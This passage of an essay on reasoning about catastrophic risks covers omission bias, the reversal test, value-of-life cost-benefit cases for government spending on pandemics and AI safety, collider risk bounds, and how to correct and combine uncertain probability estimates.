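Subjects were even more reluctant to vaccinate when told that the vaccine was dangerous only to a certain risk group, although no test could show whether their child belonged to it. Finding out first would normally be sensible, but here they would have learned nothing by waiting.

In a 1992 study, Ritov and Baron described some choices in which keeping things as they were required action. Subjects tended to let things change in those cases, so much of what looks like attachment to the status quo may be a preference for inaction.

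The bias may also affect real decisions. In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues surveyed subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping-cough vaccine, and found that parents who showed the bias were less likely to vaccinate. These readers were not typical, and some may have given answers that fitted a decision they had already made. A later study, *When taking action means accepting responsibility*, linked the bias to parents' expectation that they would feel to blame for side effects.

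Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed the whole interpretation, asking in their subtitle where the "omission" and the "bias" were. The average of 5 makes the effect look larger than it was because it excludes the subjects who weren't reluctant.

The evidence is better for moral judgements than for choices. In an experiment from a 1991 paper by Spranca, Minsk and Baron, subjects read about a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to the cayenne pepper in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one ending he recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while the opponent orders it. Ten of 33 subjects thought recommending it was worse than staying silent, and none thought the reverse. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated an experiment from that paper with 313 people and a plan registered in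 advance, and got the same pattern.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs that journals had favoured positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions.

### Why the bias doesn't refute the distinction

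In the vaccine study, the same child faces both risks, and the parent is choosing on the child's behalf. Nobody suffers for somebody else's benefit, so Foot and Woollard's reasons for the distinction don't apply. Ritov and Baron called the reluctance to vaccinate an "overgeneralization" of the distinction to a case where it is irrelevant, which leaves open that it is relevant in other cases. They define a bias as something that stops people from achieving their goals for outcomes, but a person who refuses to kill one stranger to save two may not have the goal of minimising deaths.

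Some philosophers have argued that killing may seem worse than letting die only because it looks like a loss, and people dislike a loss more than they dislike missing an equal gain. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one option was described as certain to save 200 people, 72% chose it. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% did.

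Frances Kamm answered with the example of a driver who is taking five people to hospital for an anti-venom and can get there in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. All six stand to lose their lives, yet driving on still seems wrong. The dislike of losses therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it could still distort people's judgement in less clear cases.

The experiments give people a reason to distrust the feeling that leaving a risk alone is the safe choice. If acting would harm nobody, as with the programme in the example, that feeling needs a justification.

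### The reversal test

A related error is to prefer an option merely because it keeps things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. When asked to choose among six combinations of price and reliability, about 60% of each group chose the one they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the other group's.

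To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord suggest asking anyone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be good. Someone who thinks both changes would be bad should explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side. Usually only a few levels can have that property, so it would be a coincidence if the present one did.

An official who opposes adding $5 million to NASA's $41 million budget for asteroid surveys should say whether cutting $5 million would be an improvement. If not, the official has to explain why the present figure is about right. It seems especially unlikely to be about right by coincidence if Dreier is correct that the budget grew largely because of NASA's plans for astronauts.

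The official might have a good answer. The last $5 million might have done more good in a telescope than in a hospital, while the next $5 million would do less. Changing the budget might be expensive, if it meant hiring and then dismissing astronomers. Or $41 million might be just enough to finish a survey, so that a small cut would ruin it and a small increase would add little. The test also doesn't favour spending more. Arepo, who suspected that effective altruists were spending too much on AI, would pass it by wanting to move money in one direction.

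Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. Suppose a poison in the water slightly lowers everyone's intelligence, and people take a therapy that permanently makes up for the loss. Years later the poison disappears. Nobody would put it back to stop people from becoming cleverer, which suggests that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the poison.

The same reasoning is weaker for budgets. If a private donor stopped paying $5 million towards the surveys, a government might replace the money, then sensibly withdraw its own funding when the donor returned. The surveys also need new money every year that could be spent on something else, whereas the therapy keeps working without further spending.

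Bostrom and Ord leave aside moral constraints on how people may bring about good results. Their tests can therefore expose a bad judgement about consequences, but they can't show that killing and letting die are equally bad.

### Can a government plead omission?

Woollard's permission to allow harm depends on a person's claim to their own body and belongings, which a government doesn't have. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argued that governments can't rely on the difference between acts and omissions at all. Their subject was capital punishment. They assumed for the sake of argument that each execution prevents about 18 murders, as one study of American counties had found. (Critics disputed such findings, and one showed that the evidence in another study became much weaker without Texas.)

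Every government has policies for dealing with murder. On Sunstein and Vermeule's assumption, a government that chooses policies without capital punishment chooses more murders, and can't describe that as doing nothing. Officials also can't complain, as private people can, that a duty to help others would take away their liberty. Sunstein and Vermeule concluded that capital punishment might be obligatory if the figures were right. They added that rejecting the distinction is only the beginning of the analysis, because one still has to compare the policies' costs and benefits.

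In *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State*, the law professor Youngjae Lee agreed that a government always acts in some way, but pointed out that this removes only the difference between action and inaction. A government that executes someone still stands in a different relation to that death than to a murder it failed to deter. Lee also thought Sunstein and Vermeule's argument proved too much. In 1995 the US Congress repealed the federal speed limits, and one study attributed 12,545 deaths over the next decade to the repeal. By their reasoning, the government killed those people and might be obliged to set an absurdly low speed limit. Sunstein and Vermeule could reply that fast roads also have benefits, which should be weighed against the deaths, but those benefits give no reason to call the deaths killings.

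Lee didn't think the distinction excused the government, because a government has a duty to protect its citizens. Lee discusses a reply to Sunstein and Vermeule by the legal scholar Carol Steiker, who compares the government to a mother whose boyfriend murders her child after she has failed to protect the child from his abuse. The mother can't excuse herself by saying she did nothing, but the law doesn't automatically treat her as an intentional murderer. It grades her guilt by what she knew and intended. Similarly, an official who ignores a 1% risk of catastrophe is closer to being reckless or negligent than to being a murderer.

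Lee objected to Sunstein and Vermeule that citizens let the state punish people only on certain conditions, such as proof of guilt and a punishment no harsher than the offender deserves. On this view, the state's duty to protect people doesn't cancel those conditions. An asteroid survey punishes no one, so the conditions don't limit the duty to protect in that case.

### What the distinction changes

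A duty to aid, or for a government a duty to protect, is enough to show that neglecting a risk is a costly choice. People can accept both duties and still think killing is worse than letting die. The stronger claim, that an official who neglects pandemic defences is as bad as someone who releases a virus, holds only if killing is no worse than letting die, and none of these arguments shows that.

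Suppose a death that one causes counts ten times as much as a death that one allows. The programme still beats the charity by 6,000 lives, because neither kills anyone. The weighting matters only if the programme would itself kill people. If all deaths counted equally, it could cause up to 6,000 expected deaths before it became worse than the charity. At ten to one, the limit is 600. (Many philosophers don't use a fixed ratio. They forbid killing until the number of lives at stake passes some threshold, and Sunstein and Vermeule thought that 18 lives for one was around the point where most would give way.)

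People who accept the distinction can therefore defend refusing to act when acting could do harm, even if it would probably reduce the total harm. One of Baron and Ritov's examples of omission bias is a 1972 argument against seeding hurricanes (dropping chemicals into them to weaken them). Seeding might have reduced the total damage, but the altered storm would have hurt different people, and officials would have been responsible for that. In the vaccine case one child bears both risks, whereas a town destroyed by a seeded storm gains nothing from another town's survival. But if officials had to decide before anyone could tell where the storm would land, seeding might lower every town's risk, and on Unruh's view the objection would then disappear.

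## How large is the cost if only people alive today count?

Almost all of the hundred million lives in Bostrom's calculation are those of people who don't exist yet, so a voter who doesn't care about future people can dismiss the figure. But a catastrophe could also kill the voter and most of the 8 billion people alive now. The donor in the earlier example counted only those 8 billion and still had reason to fund the programme. A government can make the same comparison, but it needs a way to weigh dollars against lives.

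### The value of a statistical life

In his asteroid figures, Posner used the value of a statistical life to put a dollar amount on deaths. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is not a sum anyone has offered to die for, and nobody knows which of the 10,000 the payment will save.

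Economists find out what people would pay by asking them or by watching what they do. For example, they look at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work, or at what people spend on bicycle helmets and smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Even the low end is more than three times the $2 million Posner used.

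The method works best for small risks. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death won't pay $5 million to avoid a 50% chance, because few people have that much. The evidence also comes from ordinary dangers such as accidents at work, and people might pay a different amount to avoid dying in a nuclear winter.

### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, used these values to argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They think the usual argument from future generations goes too far, because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive for tiny cuts in risk, which no democracy would accept.

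They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. To show the risk is significant, they use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. If such a catastrophe happens while there are fewer than 9 billion people, each person's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

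Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause pandemics, a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens, work to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They itemise $319.6 billion in costs and allow up to $400 billion. About 94% of the itemised money would go on biological threats, with at most $10 billion each for nuclear war and AI.

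They expect the whole programme to lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a global catastrophe | 0.1 percentage points |
| Multiply by 5/9, each person's chance of dying in one | 0.055 percentage points |
| Multiply by 330 million Americans | 181,500 expected lives |
| Multiply by $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
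| Discount at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |

Discounting accounts for the return that money could earn if it weren't spent today. At 7% a year, a benefit ten years away counts for about half as much as one today.

The benefit of $646 billion exceeds the cost of $400 billion, even though Shulman and Thornley chose most of the inputs to make the programme look worse. They used the lowest value of a life in the government's range and the highest of its usual discount rates. They put all the costs at the start and all the benefits at the end, and they counted only Americans. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit is still about $517 billion if only those people count.

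### How much the programme has to achieve

The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 points would be a better estimate. Imagining these worlds clarifies the claim but isn't evidence for it.

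The benefit is proportional to the cut in risk, so the programme breaks even at a cut of 0.1 × 400/646, or about 0.062 percentage points (roughly 1 in 1,600). The actual cut could therefore be more than a third smaller than the estimated 0.1 points, and the programme would still pass.

The break-even point also depends on how one values lives. Health economists often value years of life rather than lives, and American analysts often cite a limit of $50,000 per extra year in good health. Shulman and Thornley object that nobody has updated this figure since the mid-1990s, and inflation and economic growth alone would raise it above $100,000.

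| How one values the benefit | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even cut |
|---|---|---|
| $11.8 million a life, 3% discount rate | $1,610 billion | 0.025 points |
| $7 million a life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 0.062 points |
| The same, counting only Americans now alive | $517 billion | 0.077 points |
| $100,000 a year of life, 7% discount rate | $412 billion | 0.097 points |
| $50,000 a year of life, 7% discount rate | $206 billion | 0.194 points |

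If the true cut is 0.5 points, the programme passes on every row. If it is 0.1 points, it only just passes at $100,000 per year of life and fails at $50,000.

The table doesn't include the size of the original risk, but that size limits how large a reduction anyone can plausibly enter. A cut of 0.062 percentage points would remove about 3% of Ord's 1.85% risk. Bouchard, who thinks AGI almost certainly won't arrive in the next decade, would leave AI out. Ord's figures for pandemics and nuclear war give about 0.8% for the decade, so the programme would then have to remove about 8% of the risk. Someone who thinks the total risk is only 0.05% should reject the programme, because even removing all of it would be a cut of less than 0.062 points.

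Most of the programme can be justified without estimating the chance of something that has never happened. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the risk is 1% a year, and lowering it to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley project that the biological part of their programme would cost less than that. They still have to judge whether the programme would prevent a fifth of such pandemics, which is easier than judging whether it would prevent an unprecedented one.

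A programme can pass a government's cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. This one would cost about $2.2 million for each American life saved, which is cheap for a government that values a life at $7 million or more. Worldwide, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 5 million expected lives at $80,000 each, and a 0.5-point cut would lower the cost to $16,000 each. The charity in the example saves a life for $5,000. A donor who counts only living people should therefore prefer the charity for as long as it can use more money at that price, though it presumably couldn't use $400 billion.

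### A share of national income

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, made a similar calculation for AI alone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US GDP per person, which is about $85,000. The sum seems less absurd given that it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger will come once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that people could reasonably pay 5–10% of their income each year to avoid it.

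Jones compares this with Covid-19. The risk of death was about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid the virus. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile. Jones gives the comparison limited weight, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount. People also had good reason to think staying at home would slow the virus, whereas it is much less clear how much spending would reduce the risk from AI.

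The paper's model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending. People in the model give up some consumption to lower a one-off risk of extinction, and choose the amount that makes them best off. In the main case, the risk is 1% over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year.

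Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, so it almost never fell in between. (This doesn't mean there is a 65% chance that such spending is worthwhile. The percentage depends on the ranges that went in.)

How much to spend, and whether to spend at all, depends on how effective the spending is and how large the original risk is. If spending a year's GDP would remove a fifth of the removable risk rather than half, the best amount falls to 7.2% of GDP. If it would remove only a tenth, the best amount is zero. It is also zero if the original risk is 0.1% rather than 1%.

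These results are hard to reconcile with a value of $10 million a life. In the main case, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 a person and removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, which is worth $25,000. The first dollars reduce risk more than later ones, but not by enough to make up the difference. The March 2025 version of the paper seems to measure the value of a life in years of income but spending in ten-year periods, which would overstate the benefit tenfold. If so, the main case justifies no spending, and the 65% is probably much too high.

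The basic argument works without the model. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs $8,500 a person. At $10 million a life and without discounting, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by more than 0.085 percentage points, or about a twelfth of a 1% risk.

Shulman and Thornley think a much smaller sum could achieve that. They expect their $400 billion programme, which is about 0.14% of US GDP a year, to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That is nearly thirty times as much reduction per dollar as in Jones's main case. Their programme is mostly about pandemics, so both estimates could be right. But the two papers differ much more in the effect they assume the money has than in the value they place on a life, and neither paper measures that effect.

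Economists who leave out effectiveness get even larger numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) estimates how much people should be willing to give up to remove the risk entirely ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity). To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, they should be willing to give up 87.5% of all consumption every year forever. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the figure is still at least 10% a year.

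Giving up 87.5% of consumption is a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because Growiec and Prettner assume in that case that safe AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year. People would be back at today's level in about seven years. The calculation also extends over an infinite future, so it isn't limited to people alive today. The figure is the value of complete safety, which nobody knows how to achieve. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but that conclusion also requires an estimate of how much risk the extra spending would remove.

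### When is a probability small enough to ignore?

In 1999 physicists were preparing to start a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York. A few people worried that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a reaction and consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this during ten years of experiments was below 2 in 100 million, and called the figure "safe and stringent".

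The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied the figure by the 6 billion people then alive and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. Another group had said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The group withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it, and also improved the limit to 1 in 100,000, which still allows 60,000 expected deaths.

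But 2 in 100 million is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it. If colliders could easily make killer strangelets, cosmic rays would have made them too, and astronomers would see stars being destroyed. They don't, so the risk must be below a certain level, but this doesn't show how far below. Kent says that if current physics is right, the risk from the collider was exactly zero. It would therefore be wrong to say that the experiment's expected death toll was 120.

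Kent proposes that anyone who has only an upper bound on a risk should ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were equal to that bound. If not, they need a better bound or a different argument. The physicists at Brookhaven had a different argument, since they also had theoretical reasons to think that killer strangelets were impossible. Kent thought that more research before the experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bound a great deal.

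Some people involved in the decision suggested accepting any artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent saw no reason why a natural risk should justify adding an artificial one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

With 8 billion people alive, a risk that really is 2 in 100 million means 160 expected deaths. A donor who could otherwise give to the example's charity should pay at most $800,000 for a programme that would remove that risk completely. A government that valued every life at $10 million should pay up to $1.6 billion. So the probability alone isn't enough to decide whether a risk is small enough to ignore.

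### Too many worthwhile programmes

A government could get each of these calculations right and still be wrong to act on all of them. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two catastrophes, each certain to halve people's consumption at some later date. People would give up 40% of their consumption, now and later, to prevent either one. Preventing either one costs 35%, so each programme is worth its cost on its own, but people are better off paying for only one than for both.

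Paying for one programme leaves people poorer, so giving up a further share of what they have left hurts more. They would therefore give up 60% of their consumption to prevent both catastrophes, rather than 80%. If they have already given up 40%, they would give up only a third of the remainder to prevent the other catastrophe, which is less than the 35% it costs.

Many small programmes can cause the same problem. If preventing each of many catastrophes is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, Martin and Pindyck calculate that society should prevent only 17 of them. Starting with the most valuable programme doesn't always work either. In one of their examples with three catastrophes, the best choice is to prevent the two smaller ones and leave the largest. The ordinary test can still rule programmes out, because one that isn't worth its cost on its own should never go ahead.

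The ordinary test works well when the programmes are small compared with the economy and there aren't too many of them. A government could therefore approve the $400 billion programme, at 0.14% of GDP a year, without worrying much about its other plans, but it couldn't do that with a programme that took 15.8% of GDP. Martin and Pindyck model catastrophes that reduce consumption rather than kill people, so their exact figures don't apply to extinction. Large programmes to prevent extinction would still leave people with less to spend on anything else.

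### Why governments may spend too little

Governments may not fund a programme even if it is worth much more than it costs. Andrew Leigh, an economist and member of the Australian government, gave several reasons for this in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). One is that future people can't vote or pay for their own protection. The others apply even if only living people count.

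Safety from extinction is a public good. Every country benefits when any country pays for it, so each government has a reason to wait for the others. In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, fewer than 4% of the people the programme would save are American. They note that if the same cut in risk cost $1 trillion, it would be too expensive for the United States alone, on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

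Companies have a similar problem. They can earn a lot by making a technology more powerful, but much of the benefit of making it safer goes to others, including their competitors. Leigh therefore expects them to invest too much in making technology powerful and too little in making it safe.

Politicians also get little credit for preventing a disaster and more for responding to one, because voters can't see what didn't happen. Individual voters have little reason to study the subject, since one vote hardly affects the outcome.

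These are reasons to expect too little spending in general, and they don't show that any particular programme deserves more. Leigh also points out that governments may underestimate the risk because they have so little evidence. They could equally overestimate it, so the lack of evidence supports more spending only if it tends to make estimates too low.

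## Are low estimates of risk likely to be too low?

There is a reason to expect very small estimates of risk to be too low. Suppose a scientist calculates that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that this is the chance of the catastrophe assuming the scientist's argument is sound. The share of seemingly sound arguments that have a serious flaw is far higher than one in a billion.

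### The chance that the argument is wrong

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. The overall probability is then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

In Ord and colleagues' example, a scientist estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The scientist's argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. Multiplying those two chances gives one in a million, so the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the original estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

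Underestimating a risk could change a donor's decision. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people means 8 expected deaths, so no programme against it could compete with a charity that saves 2,000 lives for the same money. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000, and a programme that removed more than a quarter of the risk would be expected to save more lives than the charity.

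The next table applies the same two doubts to other estimates.

| Original estimate | After allowing for a flaw | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million | 1,000 times higher |
| 1 in a million | About 2 in a million | Twice as high |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 10% | 9.99% | Slightly lower |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | Slightly lower |

Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed raises the risk estimate only if the catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound. That is almost certainly true for an estimate of one in a billion, because nearly any other figure would be higher, but it may well be false for an estimate of 10%. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed would change a 10% estimate by less than 0.1 percentage points in either direction.

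Large doubts about an argument can change a higher risk estimate a lot, but they often lower it. Suppose an argument puts the risk from AI at 10%, but has a 50% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be only 0.1%. The overall risk is then about 5%. Allowing for flawed arguments is therefore a reason to doubt claims that a risk is negligible, but not a reason to raise an estimate from 10% to 20%.

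Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. This is only a rough guide to how often arguments are flawed, because many errors never lead to a retraction and physicists may be more careful than biologists. Even experts working on something dangerous make large mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to produce 4 to 8 megatons. It produced 15, because their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium.

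Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, gives the example of the Space Shuttle. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Someone who gave the managers' figure a 99% chance of being right and the engineers' figure 1% should have put the risk at about 1 in 9,000, eleven times what the managers said. The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two of those flights ended in catastrophic failure. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more such failures would have been about one in a million.

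### What if the argument fails?

Ord and colleagues say the hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. The result depends heavily on this term. If it were one in a million rather than one in a thousand, the corrected risk in their example would be only two in a billion.

They consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. Thorstad's future of compulsory Christmas carols is similar. Thorstad might have been wrong to give it such a tiny probability, but that wouldn't make it any likelier than countless other silly futures. The correction is large only when there is some positive reason to suspect danger,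 such as a known mechanism that scientists believe won't operate.

A second argument for safety can reduce the correction. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The extra risk in the example then falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a shared mistake undermines both arguments, the extra risk is still about one in ten million.

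Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, traces how physicists changed their arguments about whether the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that this one might, under certain assumptions. In 2003 a CERN group relied instead on Hawking radiation, a process that should make small black holes evaporate. No experiment had confirmed the process, and in 2004 one of the theory's pioneers questioned it.

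A 2008 paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano combined three arguments. Black holes of this kind should evaporate. If they didn't, they would be dangerous only if they could shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't. If they could, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this structure because each later argument still applies if the one before it fails.

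They still thought it would be too bold to treat the chance of a flaw as negligible. Johnson adds that the safety reviewers worked for CERN or had ties to it, and that one of them later called the outcome of such reviews a foregone conclusion. The three arguments were therefore less independent than arguments from three groups of strangers would have been, though this doesn't mean that the collider was dangerous.

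### Which average to use

Someone who is unsure about a probability can still calculate an expected loss, because the calculation needs only the mean of the values they think possible, weighted by how likely each is to be right. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict major risks, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

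Suppose a donor thinks each group is equally likely to be right. In 10,000 such situations, the concerned group would be right in 5,000, and 1,000 of those would end in catastrophe. The sceptics would be right in the other 5,000, and 6 of those would end in catastrophe. The total is 1,006 catastrophes in 10,000 situations, so the donor should use a probability of about 10%.

Nearly all of that comes from the higher figure. If the sceptics had said one in a million, the donor's answer would still be 10%. To bring it down to about 1%, the donor would have to lower the weight on the concerned group from 50% to about 5%. So the sceptics have to convince the donor that the other side is almost certainly wrong. It isn't enough for them to make their own figure smaller. (Chappell's argument about high-stakes models works in the same way.)

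Researchers sometimes combine forecasts by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together and taking the appropriate root, instead of using the ordinary mean. The odds here are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832, which combine to about 1 to 58, or 1.7%. That is about a sixth of the ordinary mean of 10%. At 1.7%, the $10 million programme has to remove one part in 68,000 of the risk to break even with the charity, compared with one part in 400,000 at 10%.

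The ordinary mean suits a donor who believes that one of the groups is right but doesn't know which. Combining odds makes more sense if every forecaster is making a noisy guess at the same number, and it often does well on ordinary questions that people can check later. The median, or middle answer, is also common because a single extreme answer can't distort it. If 99 people say 0.01% and one says 50%, the median is 0.01% and the mean is 0.51%. The median is better if the last person misread the question. But if there is a 1% chance that this person knows something the others don't, the median leaves out almost all of the risk.

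The median and mean can differ widely in real surveys. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, respondents asked about the next hundred years gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 14.4%, that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

### The dismal theorem

A mean can become infinite if terrible outcomes get worse faster than they get less likely. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman proved a result about climate change that he called the dismal theorem. In its simplest form it is:

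E[c<sup>−η</sup>] = ∞

Here E means expected value, c is future consumption as a fraction of today's, and η measures how much more an extra dollar matters as people get poorer. If η is 1, an extra dollar matters ten times as much to someone with a tenth of the consumption.

Suppose η is 1, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 100 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on forever. The first possibility contributes 10 × 1/10 = 1 to the expected value of an extra dollar in the future. The second contributes 100 × 1/100 = 1, as does every later one, so the sum has no limit. Statisticians call a distribution like this fat-tailed. If each step were a hundred times less likely than the one before, the total would be only about 1.1.

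Weitzman argued that people have too little data to know how widely the results of warming might vary, and that this uncertainty is enough to produce a fat tail. Taken literally, his theorem implies that people should give up almost everything today to guarantee a small amount of consumption in the future, though Weitzman didn't take it literally. Assuming a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends mostly on the limit chosen.

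The climate economist William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman was right to stress how much the choice of distribution matters, but that the theorem holds only in special cases, where the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar becomes infinite as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay any amount to avoid even a minuscule chance of losing everything, which nobody does.

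Nordhaus's reply is convincing about infinite expected loss. That problem doesn't arise anyway for a donor who counts only living people, since a catastrophe can't kill more than 8 billion of them. But a finite version of the problem remains, because a small chance that a risk is much higher than estimated can still account for most of the expected loss.

### Doubt also shrinks what a programme achieves

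So far the uncertainty has concerned *p*, the probability of the catastrophe. Donors are just as unsure about the benefits of their programmes, but uncertainty about benefits usually makes a project look worse. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, explained the reason in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

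A restaurant with three five-star reviews is probably not better than one with 200 reviews that average 4.75. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate handled this problem by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, three five-star reviews give a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 give 4.70.

Karnofsky proposed doing something similar for charities. One starts with a prior, a view of how good such projects usually are, and combines it with the estimate for the project in question. If both have normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the adjusted estimate is:

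(m/s² + e/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

The prior has mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the estimate is *e*, and *t* is the standard deviation of its error. The less reliable the estimate, the less it counts. With a prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 10 becomes:

| Standard deviation of the estimate's error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

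More extreme claims usually have larger errors. If an estimate of X has an error with a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 when X is 1 but only about 0.01 when X is 100. Karnofsky thought this dealt with Pascal's mugging, because a stranger who promises a bigger reward becomes less worth paying.

The adjustment can reverse the donor's choice in the running example. Suppose grants of $10 million save 1,000 lives on average, with a standard deviation of 1,000. Suppose also that the programme's estimate of 8,000 lives has an error of 4,000, and the charity's estimate of 2,000 lives has an error of 200. The adjusted figures are then about 1,410 lives for the programme and 1,960 for the charity, so the donor should pick the charity. If the programme's error were 2,000, its adjusted figure would be 2,400 lives, and the donor should pick the programme.

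*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on LessWrong, objects mainly to the prior just described. Because that prior is a normal distribution, it makes extreme values almost impossible, and only about one grant in 800 billion would save 8,000 lives. A donor who starts out that certain will reject nearly any evidence to the contrary, and it is hard to see how they could have learned enough about grants to be so certain.

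The reply also warns against applying a prior twice. If the person who made the estimate had already lowered it because it seemed too good to be true, lowering it again for the same reason would make it too small.

A less extreme prior treats projects as varying by multiples. Suppose the typical project has a value of 1 and one standard deviation is a factor of ten, so a value of 100 is unusual but not absurd. An estimate of 1,000, also uncertain by a factor of ten, then shrinks to an average of about 119, which is still much better than most projects. Under this prior, a higher estimate with the same proportional error always leads to a higher adjusted value, so the disappearing rewards in Karnofsky's formula came from the shape of the prior.

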